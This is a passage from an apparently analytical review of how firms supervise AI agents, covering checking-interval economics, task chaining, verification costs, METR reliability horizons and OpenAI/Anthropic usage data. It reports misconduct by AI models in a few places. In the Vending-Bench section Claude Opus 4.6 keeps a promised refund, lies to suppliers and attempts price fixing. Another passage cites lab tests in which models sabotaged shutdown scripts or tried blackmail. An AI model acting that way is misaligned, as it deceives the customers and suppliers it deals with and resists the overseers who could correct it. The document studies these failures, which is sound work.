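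A firm would want to limit an agent's total daily payments as well as each single payment, because the agent could make the same mistake 500 times in an afternoon. Treating failures as independent understates this risk.

### Missed errors, scarce reviewers and careless rivals

If a reviewer catches only a share *r* of errors, approval is worth its cost when *r* × *e* × *L* is greater than *c*. In the $100,000 example, a reviewer who catches half of the errors saves $50 for every $10 spent. Below a catch rate of 10%, approval costs more than it saves. It is not known how well reviewers sustain their attention. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* discusses Magentic-UI, a research prototype in which users plan jointly with agents and approve risky actions. Its developers tested it on benchmarks, with simulated users and in qualitative studies, but these tests don't show that supervision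 with many approvals stays effective over long periods or at high volume.

Suppose the agent can redo faulty work, and the reviewer catches 80% of faulty blocks, however long they are. About one of the first agent's errors per 5,000 steps then gets past review, whether the firm checks every ten steps or every 95. More frequent checks reduce rework, but the firm needs more accurate checks to reduce the number of missed errors. In practice, a reviewer probably misses more in a long block, which is a reason to keep blocks short.

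Each check costs more when the reviewer's time is scarce. If the only person who understands the accounts gives up work worth $40 for every check, the first agent's best interval between checks rises from 95 steps to about 181, and the threshold for approval rises from $10,000 to $40,000, even though the agent has not improved. Less frequent checking could therefore reflect either a better agent or a busier reviewer.

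A rival that drops a worthwhile approval saves $10 per action but adds an expected loss of $100, so with enough actions it should lose money. But if it would pay only $5,000 of the $100,000, because it would go bankrupt first or because its customers bear the rest, its expected loss is $5 and dropping the approval is profitable. How far liability rules can make it bear the rest is a legal question. Delay can also make an approval not worth its cost. If waiting for approval loses an average of $95 of profit per action, the check costs $105 in total, and even a careful firm that bears all its losses would drop it.

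### One check at the end of a chain

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models the same trade-off in a firm. The firm's work is an ordered sequence of steps, all of which must succeed. A person can do a step, or AI can do it and a person can check the result. The firm can also form a *chain*, in which AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last one. For example, a data scientist might define the question herself, let AI find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then check only the draft.

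The expected time for a chain of AI steps is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds. Adding a step lowers that probability but saves a separate check, so giving AI a step that would take less time by hand can still save time overall. In the paper's example, AI succeeds at three consecutive steps with probabilities of 95%, 30% and 90%. If each step is handled separately, the first two take less time by hand, and the whole job takes 35.4 units of working time. Chaining all three takes 15.6 units, even though AI usually fails at the middle step.

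The chain in this example succeeds only about one time in four, so the worker checks nearly four attempts on average before accepting one. The total cost is still low because a failed attempt costs only the check. If each failure also did about seven units of damage, the chain would lose its advantage over the original arrangement. The result therefore applies much better to drafts and analyses than to payments.

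In the basic model, running the AI is free, and a long chain takes no longer to check than its last step alone. Demirer and colleagues say that the same forces operate if firms pay for each use, or if a longer chain takes somewhat longer to check. They seem right about the direction, but these assumptions greatly affect how long an agent runs unchecked. In the earlier illustration, an agent whose steps are free should run for about 1,000 steps between checks instead of 95, although nearly two blocks in three would fail. If steps are free but reading each one takes $1 of the reviewer's time, the best interval is 95 steps again. When both steps and reading are free, the best interval grows in proportion to reliability rather than its square root, so an agent ten times as reliable should run ten times as long between checks.

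In the paper's model, the order of steps also affects whether a firm uses AI and how many checks it needs. The paper compares two workflows made of the same four steps, two of them hard for AI and two easier. If hard and easy steps alternate, using no AI is cheapest. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI does both with a single check. The firm's use of AI also changes in jumps as the AI improves. In a two-step workflow, the firm uses no AI while the AI's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person checks it. Above that, AI does both steps in a chain. A small improvement in the AI can therefore end human work on a step after a long period in which better models barely changed how the firm was organised.

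In the long run, the firm can also redesign jobs. A worker who checks only the last step of a chain doesn't need the skills for the earlier steps, so the firm may hire a lower-paid worker to check it. The model assumes that this worker still recognises every failure. But a person who can judge whether a report reads well may not notice that the AI used the wrong year's data.

Demirer and colleagues test the model against records of which tasks people do with AI. AI work appears in consecutive blocks more often than chance would produce, and similar steps are more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI also does the neighbouring steps. For one dataset, practitioners had documented the order of the steps. For the other, the researchers had a language model generate the order, though they found that it largely matched real workflows elsewhere. This is decent evidence that neighbouring steps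 affect one another, but the data don't cover checks, so they can't show whether people stopped checking between steps.

### Why the last human step can become more valuable

The requirement that every step succeed comes from the economist Michael Kremer's older O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor as saying the model implies that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

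Suppose a product worth $1,000 needs nine machine steps and one human step, and extra care would raise the human's success rate from 90% to 95%. If each machine step succeeds 90% of the time, that care is worth about $19, because the product will probably fail anyway. If each succeeds 99% of the time, the care is worth about $46. A firm with better machines therefore has more reason to pay for a good final check, as long as the check still improves the outcome.

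A 2026 paper by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applies the O-ring model to AI. As Demirer and colleagues describe it, automation again happens several steps at a time, but because workers reallocate their time rather than because the steps are adjacent. A clerk who no longer does nine of the steps can spend the whole day on the tenth and do it better, so a machine has to meet a higher standard to take over that step. This protects the clerk's job only while the extra attention helps. In later human-machine chess, human input made the result worse, so an O-ring model would favour removing the person.

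Supervision can also include telling the agent clearly what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by Zoë Hitzig and co-authors, studies about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. It is not an economic model, but its results are relevant to these models. Each instruction led to about five agent actions when users showed little knowledge of the task, and about 12 when they were experts. If experts differed only in needing less effort to check the agent's work, they would check more often under the interval formula. It seems likelier that their instructions cause fewer failures or that they hand over larger pieces of work. The study can't separate these explanations, and it relies on Claude to rate how expert each user was.

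In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding agent, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) read the Anthropic results as showing that supervision, verification and coordination determine how much value firms get from delegation. If so, firms with knowledgeable supervisors can let agents run longer, which keeps those supervisors worth their wages.

### Checking as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in the economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is the expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for the true result to emerge and divided by the expert's experience. A programmer finds out within milliseconds whether code compiles, but a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. They argue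 that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because people can judge the output in seconds.

In their model, a task is worth automating if AI does it for less than a person's wage. It is affordable to verify if checking costs less than a budget *B*, the most anyone will pay for safety on that task. Tasks that meet both conditions form the "Safe Industrial Zone". Those that are worth automating but too expensive to verify form the "Runaway Risk Zone". More computing power eventually makes every task cheap enough to automate, but it doesn't make human checking cheaper, so the Runaway Risk Zone grows.

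Catalini and colleagues also expect good checkers to become rarer. People learn to check work by first doing it, and AI is taking over the junior jobs where they learned. In the model, people lose experience at a steady rate and replenish it through routine work or simulated practice. If routine work shrinks and practice doesn't increase, experience falls, verification gets more expensive and it becomes affordable to check fewer tasks. Senior staff speed up this decline when their corrections become training data for the systems that replace them.

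Using AI to check AI could reduce the need for human checks, but Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the agent's blind spots, so that measured checking rises while actual reliability falls. For example, if an agent errs once in 1,000 steps and an independent checker misses a tenth of the errors, one error per 10,000 steps gets through. If half of the errors come from a shared blind spot and the checker misses all of those, more than one error per 2,000 steps gets through. Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty for shared errors, but its correct size is an empirical question.

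The paper's account of scarce attention is persuasive, but its formula for verification cost is crude. Taken literally, the formula implies that a result that takes a year to emerge costs 365 times as much to verify as one that takes a day, although an auditor can often find a mistake long before its consequences appear. The paper partly allows for this by recommending monitoring tools that shorten the wait.

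The prediction that firms will use agents in the Runaway Risk Zone needs a further assumption, because a firm can still leave a task to people if checking an agent costs too much. The firm gains from using an unchecked agent only if its share of the expected loss is smaller than the saving. Catalini and colleagues think this will often be true, because firms keep the gains and others bear much of the risk. The zone's danger therefore depends on who pays for failures. They acknowledge that liability and insurance could change the budget *B*, but their core model takes it as given.

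The paper is weaker evidence for the claims about goals. It describes agents from the outset as acting with "broad agency rather than narrow instructions", so it can't show that buyers prefer such agents. One equation is built on the assumption that alignment with human intentions declines as the gap between automation and verification widens, unless people spend enough time on oversight. It would predict drift even for a program that only matches invoices. Catalini and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which AI models sabotaged shutdown scripts or tried blackmail, but the economic model doesn't explain why a system would acquire such goals.

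### A world of tools and a world of agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the most direct estimate of what society would lose by doing without agents. It simulates economic growth from 2025 to 2045 in two extreme scenarios. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job at least as well as people, and firms can make as many copies of them as their computing power allows. The copies work in research as well as production, so the number of researchers no longer depends on the human population.

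On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points per year faster than Tool World. The median difference is 2.6 points, and Tool World grows faster in about 2% of the simulations, where agents are inefficient and short of computing power. The report variously gives Agent World's economy in 2045 as three, 3.6 or nearly four times as large as Tool World's. A few simulations in which Agent World's economy is several orders of magnitude larger raise the average. A steady difference of 2.6 points would make it only about two-thirds larger after 20 years.

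Sytsma concludes that the economic incentives to develop autonomous AI are substantial. A government or a large investor might well agree, but the result has little to do with how often a firm should check an agent. In the Agent World scenario, developers have already made agents safe and aligned, so checks have no costly failures to prevent. The Tool World scenario grows slowly largely because the model defines it as limited by the supply of people.

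Most options open to firms lie between the two scenarios. An agent that does four days of accounting and then waits for the controller's signature replaces a lot of human labour, which Tool World rules out, but isn't fully autonomous. However, the report finds that partial use of agents in research brings much smaller gains than near-complete use. In simulations where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce by 2045, growth is 25 or more percentage points higher than in Tool World. If that is right, the largest gains would come from removing people as a limit on research. That could create strong pressure for fewer checks in research, but it doesn't imply that each agent should have an open-ended goal.

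### What the agent is asked to do

These models can show when a firm would pay for fewer checks, but they reveal little about what goals it would assign. Demirer and colleagues' model and the interval calculation both take the sequence of steps as given and treat each step as either a success or a failure. If the finance director's agent improves cash flow by paying small suppliers late, a reviewer who looks only for mistakes may find none. A lower *e* would let the agent run for longer, but it would not make late payment more acceptable. In the sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of those on how to do it.

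*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of goals, though it has no formal model. It considers agents that search, negotiate and pay on a person's behalf, and treats demand for them as *derived demand*, meaning that people want the outcome rather than the agent itself, as Gwern also argued. People will use an agent if it makes better decisions than they would, or if its decisions are similar or somewhat worse but it saves them a lot of effort. In the second case, careful checking would use up the effort saved. For example, someone who lets an agent book a slightly overpriced flight to avoid an hour of searching won't spend an hour checking the fare.

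The essay forecasts that firms will adopt agents in three stages. First, people use agents for separate tasks within existing procedures and still make the decisions themselves. Agents then take over more of the routine steps, while people spend their time on judgement, relationships and oversight. Finally, firms redesign the procedures around agents, which may deal directly with other agents. The essay does not show that a firm would gain from moving past the second stage.

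Shahidi and colleagues also warn that choices that are sensible for each person can make everyone worse off. AI makes applying for jobs so easy that many employers now report several times as many applications as before, but an applicant who stopped using it would only fall behind. Similar pressure could make people rely on agents they would rather do without, even if the agents never caused an accident.

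Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread according to how complex people's preferences are in a given market. A home seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, so an AI agent could pursue that goal for weeks on a short instruction. A buyer may care about natural light, nearby parks and much else that she has never put into words, so an agent would often need to ask her. If this prediction is right, firms will first give agents broad objectives in markets where a few numbers describe most of what matters.

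## Experiments and field studies of agents working with people

In the economic models, how long a firm should let an agent run depends largely on how often the agent fails, but the models use invented failure rates. Experiments can measure real failure rates, and a few also measure what people add when they work with an agent. Most of the experiments are capability tests, which show what a developer could sell but not what buyers want.

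### Reliability on long tasks

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements. In March 2026 the test suite had about 230 tasks, the shortest lasting a second and none longer than 30 hours. An agent attempts each one several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The curve from which METR reads off the horizons is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve reaches 0.8 at the 80% horizon, where *t* = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). The two horizons are further apart when the curve is shallower.

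Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only 3 hours 6 minutes. METR warns that its suite can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A buyer could therefore hand over two days of work if failure half the time is acceptable, but only a morning's work if the model must succeed four times in five.

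Many tasks need a much higher success rate than that. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Like the earlier calculation of checking intervals, it assumes a constant failure rate, here for each minute the task would take a human. If *t* is the task's length and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success halves with each additional *h*, so P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*). Setting this to 0.99 gives *t* = *h* × ln(1/0.99)/ln 2, or about 1.45% of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, that is 14 minutes.

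The same formula gives an 80% horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes, which is 32% of the 50% horizon and well above the measured figure. Assuming a constant failure rate therefore overestimates success on fairly short tasks, at least on METR's numbers. The table compares the constant-rate curve with two curves that pass through both measured values, METR's own and a Weibull curve. The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, lets the failure rate fall as the task goes on. All three curves set the 50% horizon at exactly 16 hours.

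| Chance of success | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 98% | 28 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min | 2 min |

The bottom rows are not very reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and one broken task could change the result. But on all three curves, a model that can sometimes do two days of work may be dependable only for jobs of a few minutes.

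Part of the gap may come from how METR fits the curve. METR (2026) examined this for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Models occasionally fail tasks that ought to be trivial, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Errors in the human completion times also widen the difference between the two horizons. For models that were recent at the time, other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. An adjustment that large would take Mythos Preview's figure past Ord's prediction, so the shortfall may not be real.

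The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences between tasks. METR examined the results of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When failures are concentrated in certain tasks, a firm can reduce checks by finding out which tasks the agent handles and checking only the others. It would have to check everything if failures occurred at random, as in Ord's model.

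Measuring how often an agent fails takes many runs, however. An agent has to complete about 300 runs without a failure before its owner can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. A payables department processes 300 invoices in a few days, but a company that closes its books monthly would need 25 years to reach 300 closes. It could test the agent on past months instead, as long as they resemble future ones. Long tasks tend to be rarer than short ones, so a firm will usually have less evidence about the jobs where a failure wastes the most work.

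*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are closer to every four months. But the same proportional increase in horizon can represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than those that take two. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

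In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

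### The same measure on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, which most office work lacks. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rougher estimate for the work that OpenAI's own researchers give to agents. From March to October 2026, the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The October figures would put an agent's 50% horizon for this work at something like two hours.

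The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Both tasks are in software, supposedly the agents' best field, but monitoring a training run is more like monitoring a bank feed than writing code. A buyer therefore can't infer much about how well agents will do a task from the field it belongs to.

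The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

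Naam's comparison shows that a firm shouldn't set its checking intervals by a benchmark, but it is weaker evidence of how wrong the benchmark is. He extrapolated his benchmark estimates from a general index of model capability and didn't use METR measurements of the same agents. METR also times people who are new to the task, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Researchers may also intervene because they have had a better idea, not because the agent needs help. Still, even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of three or four times, and the messiness of real work seems the most likely reason for it.

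### Whole jobs without help

To replace a worker rather than make one faster, a firm would need an agent that can do the entire job. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each agent got the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent produced work that met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

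The score dates from October 2025. Agents on sale a year later are much stronger, so it is now useful mainly as a baseline. The test was also stricter than ordinary freelance work, because the agents had to deliver acceptable work in one attempt, whereas a freelancer can usually show the client a draft and fix what the client dislikes. A low score therefore rules out full replacement on those projects, but an agent might still have done most of the work for a freelancer who knew what to fix.

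The type of mistake matters as much as the number. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 customer-service tasks at a simulated shop for computer parts. Even the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them in December 2025. Weak models used the tools wrongly, for example by entering "gold" where the software expected a customer number. When strong models failed, it was mostly because they missed an obvious inference. In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It retrieved one from a parent who wanted a refund for a child's purchase and mentioned that the package had just arrived. The model did not flag the ticket as a return, although a customer who already has the goods must be asking for one.

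A supervisor would spot the first kind of error immediately, because the search fails or returns nonsense. She would have to read the tickets herself to catch the second kind, and reading them is most of the job. As models improve, the remaining mistakes may well be harder to find, which would offset some of the benefit of making fewer of them.

Research is harder still to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may judge work on their own questions harshly.

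METR's November update reports a similar result on a different task. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In both studies, the agents could carry out the work but fell short at deciding what was worth doing or judging whether the result was good. Firms could respond by delegating long stretches of execution and leaving those decisions to people, much as Shah proposed.

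### Telling a model to run a shop

The closest thing to an experiment on open-ended goals is a series of small shops run by AI models. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in early 2025. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and stay solvent for months. Each step is easy on its own, and the simulation tests whether the model can keep running the business sensibly.

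Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first round, ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Sonnet misjudged when a delivery would arrive, concluded that the business had failed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Because of this risk, Sonnet's average would be much more attractive to a buyer with a hundred machines than to a buyer with one.

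A second version runs for a simulated year, with instructions for the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 set a record by finishing with about $8,000 on average, though Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Some of its methods were dishonest. It promised a customer a refund but kept the money, gave suppliers false information to get better prices, and tried to fix prices with competing agents.

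Like the agent that improves cash flow by paying small suppliers late, the model was still pursuing its assigned goal. Its behaviour shows that a model's profit score can rise along with conduct that a real owner would have to answer for. The test probably exaggerates how often this would happen, because the instruction practically encourages such conduct and is shorter than one a real shopkeeper would give, and because Andon Labs saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation.

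In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, while people restocked the shelves on its instructions. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to anyone who argued for one, and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. These were fairly harmless failures of competence, and people were in no danger of losing control of the shop.

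The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and went much better. The shop opened branches in other cities and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to better tools and to procedures, such as making the agent look up prices and delivery times before it quoted for a new product. It also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but this helped little because the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were Claude models, and the chief executive seems to have had the same tendency to please as the shopkeeper, which is the kind of shared blind spot that Catalini and colleagues warn about.

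The shop improved partly because its designers replaced some of the open-ended goal with rules. Employees still had to help the agent out of awkward situations with customers. This fits well with Grace's expectation that buyers will want moderately goal-directed systems, but neither shop was a direct test of it, because no rival shop sold the same goods using an agent with a fixed product list and a human manager. Such a comparison would cost little to run and would provide more evidence about economic selection than another round of Vending-Bench.

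### Comparisons between more and less autonomy

A few studies compare a more autonomous product with a less autonomous one, or people with AI against people without it. The study closest to the question of tools and agents is Yang and co-authors (2026), which matched similar tasks across two products from the AI company Perplexity: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, which carries out the work. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary of the results, Computer did substantially more of the work for its users, reduced the time to completion, and widened the range of tasks they attempted.

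This comparison supports Gwern's argument that users value an AI's ability to act, but it is weaker evidence about supervision. It matches tasks but not people, so those who pick Computer may be keener to delegate or may have prepared their requests better. The products also differ in more than autonomy. Even a perfect comparison would not show whether Computer's users wanted to skip approvals or only to avoid doing the work by hand.

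Ju and Aral, in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), randomly paired 2,310 people with either another person or an AI agent to produce advertisements in a shared workspace. People working with an agent produced 60% more per worker than those working with another person, with better text but worse images. In a real campaign, the two groups' advertisements performed about equally well. A firm could clearly profit from an agent that works under a person's supervision on a short, bounded task. But the experiment had no teams made up only of agents, so it doesn't show whether the person's contribution was worth the wage.

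Older research did include AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. It outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than AI alone when the AI was better, as in later human-machine chess. Combinations did best at creating content and worst at making decisions.

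That finding suggests that a human check doesn't always improve the outcome. But the experiments predate agents, and most participants were combining their own judgement with a machine's on a single question. A controller who catches a wrong posting before the books close is doing a different task, and she can compare the posting with the bank statement. The study still suggests that reviewers won't improve results in some jobs, and that firms should measure whether theirs do.

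Users can misjudge whether AI saves them time. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers work on 246 tasks in their own projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but users may still misjudge the effect. A firm that relies on its staff's impressions could keep a product that slows its work, and the market would then select useful products less reliably than textbook economics predicts.

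When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. This spoiled the estimate, since the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, but it revealed a strong preference for having AI help. It didn't show whether developers wanted to supervise the AI more or less, because they weren't offered that choice.

Office workers have responded more weakly to less autonomous tools. In a field experiment, employees received an AI assistant for email, meetings and writing (Dillon et al., 2025; also summarised by Johnston et al.). They saved a useful amount of time, especially on email, but showed little sign of doing more tasks or different ones.

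### When review becomes the slow step

If agents produce work faster than people can check it, checking becomes the bottleneck. Programmers submit proposed changes as *pull requests*, which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the program. In a study of 802 developers, He et al. (July 2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. If each request takes as long to review as before, a team that used to spend ten hours a week on review now needs almost 21. If it still spends only ten, it has to let requests queue, spend less than half as long on each, or leave some unreviewed.

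A count of pull requests can't show which of these happens, or how much useful software results. Developers may also split the same work into smaller requests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured later stages and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Johnston and colleagues cite Demirer's work to support the point that later steps done by people remain bottlenecks.

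Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the size of such a bottleneck. If the 180% increase means that coding became 2.8 times faster, and every other step took as long as before, then a 30% rise in releases implies that coding originally took about 36% of the time. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages may not describe the same projects, but it shows why a software firm might gain more from faster review than from a better coding agent.

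A firm can speed up review by dropping checks on low-risk changes, writing better automatic tests, or hiring more reviewers. Only the first clearly reduces supervision, and it's risky when work that looks complete can contain mistakes. TechRadar notes that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision for this reason, and that the mistakes can take people a lot of work to correct.

Judging by the figure for downloads, customer demand may be a further limit. If customers don't want the additional releases, removing the reviewers would only produce unwanted software sooner. Part of the slow human work between writing code and releasing it is deciding what is worth building, and a firm that skipped that step to save time could add many features without gaining users.

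## Usage records: how much work people hand over and how they supervise it

OpenAI, which sells the agent Codex, and Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, have published large studies of their usage logs, which record how much work people hand over to agents and how closely they watch it. Both companies would like to show that people trust agents with more and more work, and outsiders can't check most of the data. To protect privacy, the researchers mostly had language models sort the sessions into categories and then analysed the totals.

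### The move from ChatGPT to Codex

Johnston and colleagues compare three groups of OpenAI users: people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own workers. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and grew fastest among people who aren't software developers. The table shows how far each group had moved to Codex by 11 June.

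| | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who had used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in the past week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a stored set of instructions in the past week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

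Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. An agent writes many of them during a job, so Codex looks much more widespread when measured by its share of tokens than by its share of users. Among individual users, the average Codex user got at least 20 times as much output from Codex as the average ChatGPT user got from ChatGPT. A minority of heavy users also dominates the totals inside firms. Codex produced 88.3% of all output generated by engineers at outside organisations, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's output. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that even at OpenAI, Codex's share of the average worker's output was somewhat over 85%, lower than its share of the total.

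The heavy users may matter most to a company deciding what to build next, but the 17.3% is a better guide to whether firms in general have turned to agents. That figure has risen quickly from barely above zero in August 2025. Still, Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* points out that most people who use AI are still chatting with it.

People also use Codex without handing over work. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of exchanges in Codex involved at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT. In the remaining 40% or so of Codex exchanges, Codex answered without using any tool, much as a chatbot would.

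At OpenAI, Codex's share of output in departments such as legal and recruiting rose from about 20% in early April to about 75% within a month. But OpenAI's staff had no usage limits, and the company was running training sessions to get every department to adopt Codex. A law firm that pays for each hour of agent time and answers to clients for the result faces a different decision. Lawyers at outside organisations got only 1.9% of their output from Codex on average. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI isn't a typical organisation and present it as an example of what happens when there are few barriers to adoption.

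### Requests for longer tasks

To estimate how much work people request, Johnston and colleagues gave a language model a sample of Codex conversations and asked it how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI. The sample covers 0.1% of the individual users who let OpenAI train on their data. The share of these users who made at least one request for more than eight hours of work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The increase is given as nearly tenfold in the paper's abstract, which counts from the start of the year. The share who asked for more than one hour of work rose from 35.4% to 70.2% between December and May.

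This is good evidence that people want longer tasks done, but it probably overstates how much the typical request has grown. A user counts after one long request in a month, so the share also rises when people use Codex more. If one request in 1,000 is for more than eight hours of work, someone who makes 21 requests a month has a 2.1% chance of making at least one long request, and someone who makes 296 has a 25.6% chance. A fourteenfold increase in use would therefore explain the whole rise without any change in what people ask for. The rise probably reflects both heavier use and larger requests.

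The time estimates are also rough. The researchers tested the language model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the fastest solvers' times and were generally too long, though the fastest solvers aren't typical programmers. A contest problem takes minutes or a few hours, so the test doesn't measure how well the model recognises a full day's work. OpenAI describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

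A request also doesn't show that the agent finished the job or that nobody checked it. People were more than twice as likely to ask for over an hour of work in the first message of a conversation as in the fourth, which suggests that they hand over a large piece of work and then ask for corrections. This pattern fits a bounded task with review at the end.

### Several agents at once

An agent that works for half an hour leaves its user free to start another. More than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents running at once at some point in the week, and 28.6% of those at OpenAI had five or more. These figures are peaks, and an overlap of just over 30 seconds counts as simultaneous use, so they don't show how many agents people run in a normal working hour. Someone running five agents can give each an average of at most 12 minutes of attention an hour, and would find it nearly impossible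 to approve every action. Parallel use is therefore indirect evidence that people check agents less while they work. It is weak evidence about review afterwards, which Johnston and colleagues describe as a large part of what the heaviest users do.

The median OpenAI worker ran agents for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, daily running time was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, and had grown by 88% since early April. Running times were much lower outside OpenAI, where the median user ran agents only occasionally, but daily running time at the 99th percentile grew by about 25% in organisations and 50% among individuals.

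These totals add up the hours of all of a person's agents, so they don't measure how long each run lasts. Seventy-one hours could come from three agents running continuously or from 284 jobs of 15 minutes each.

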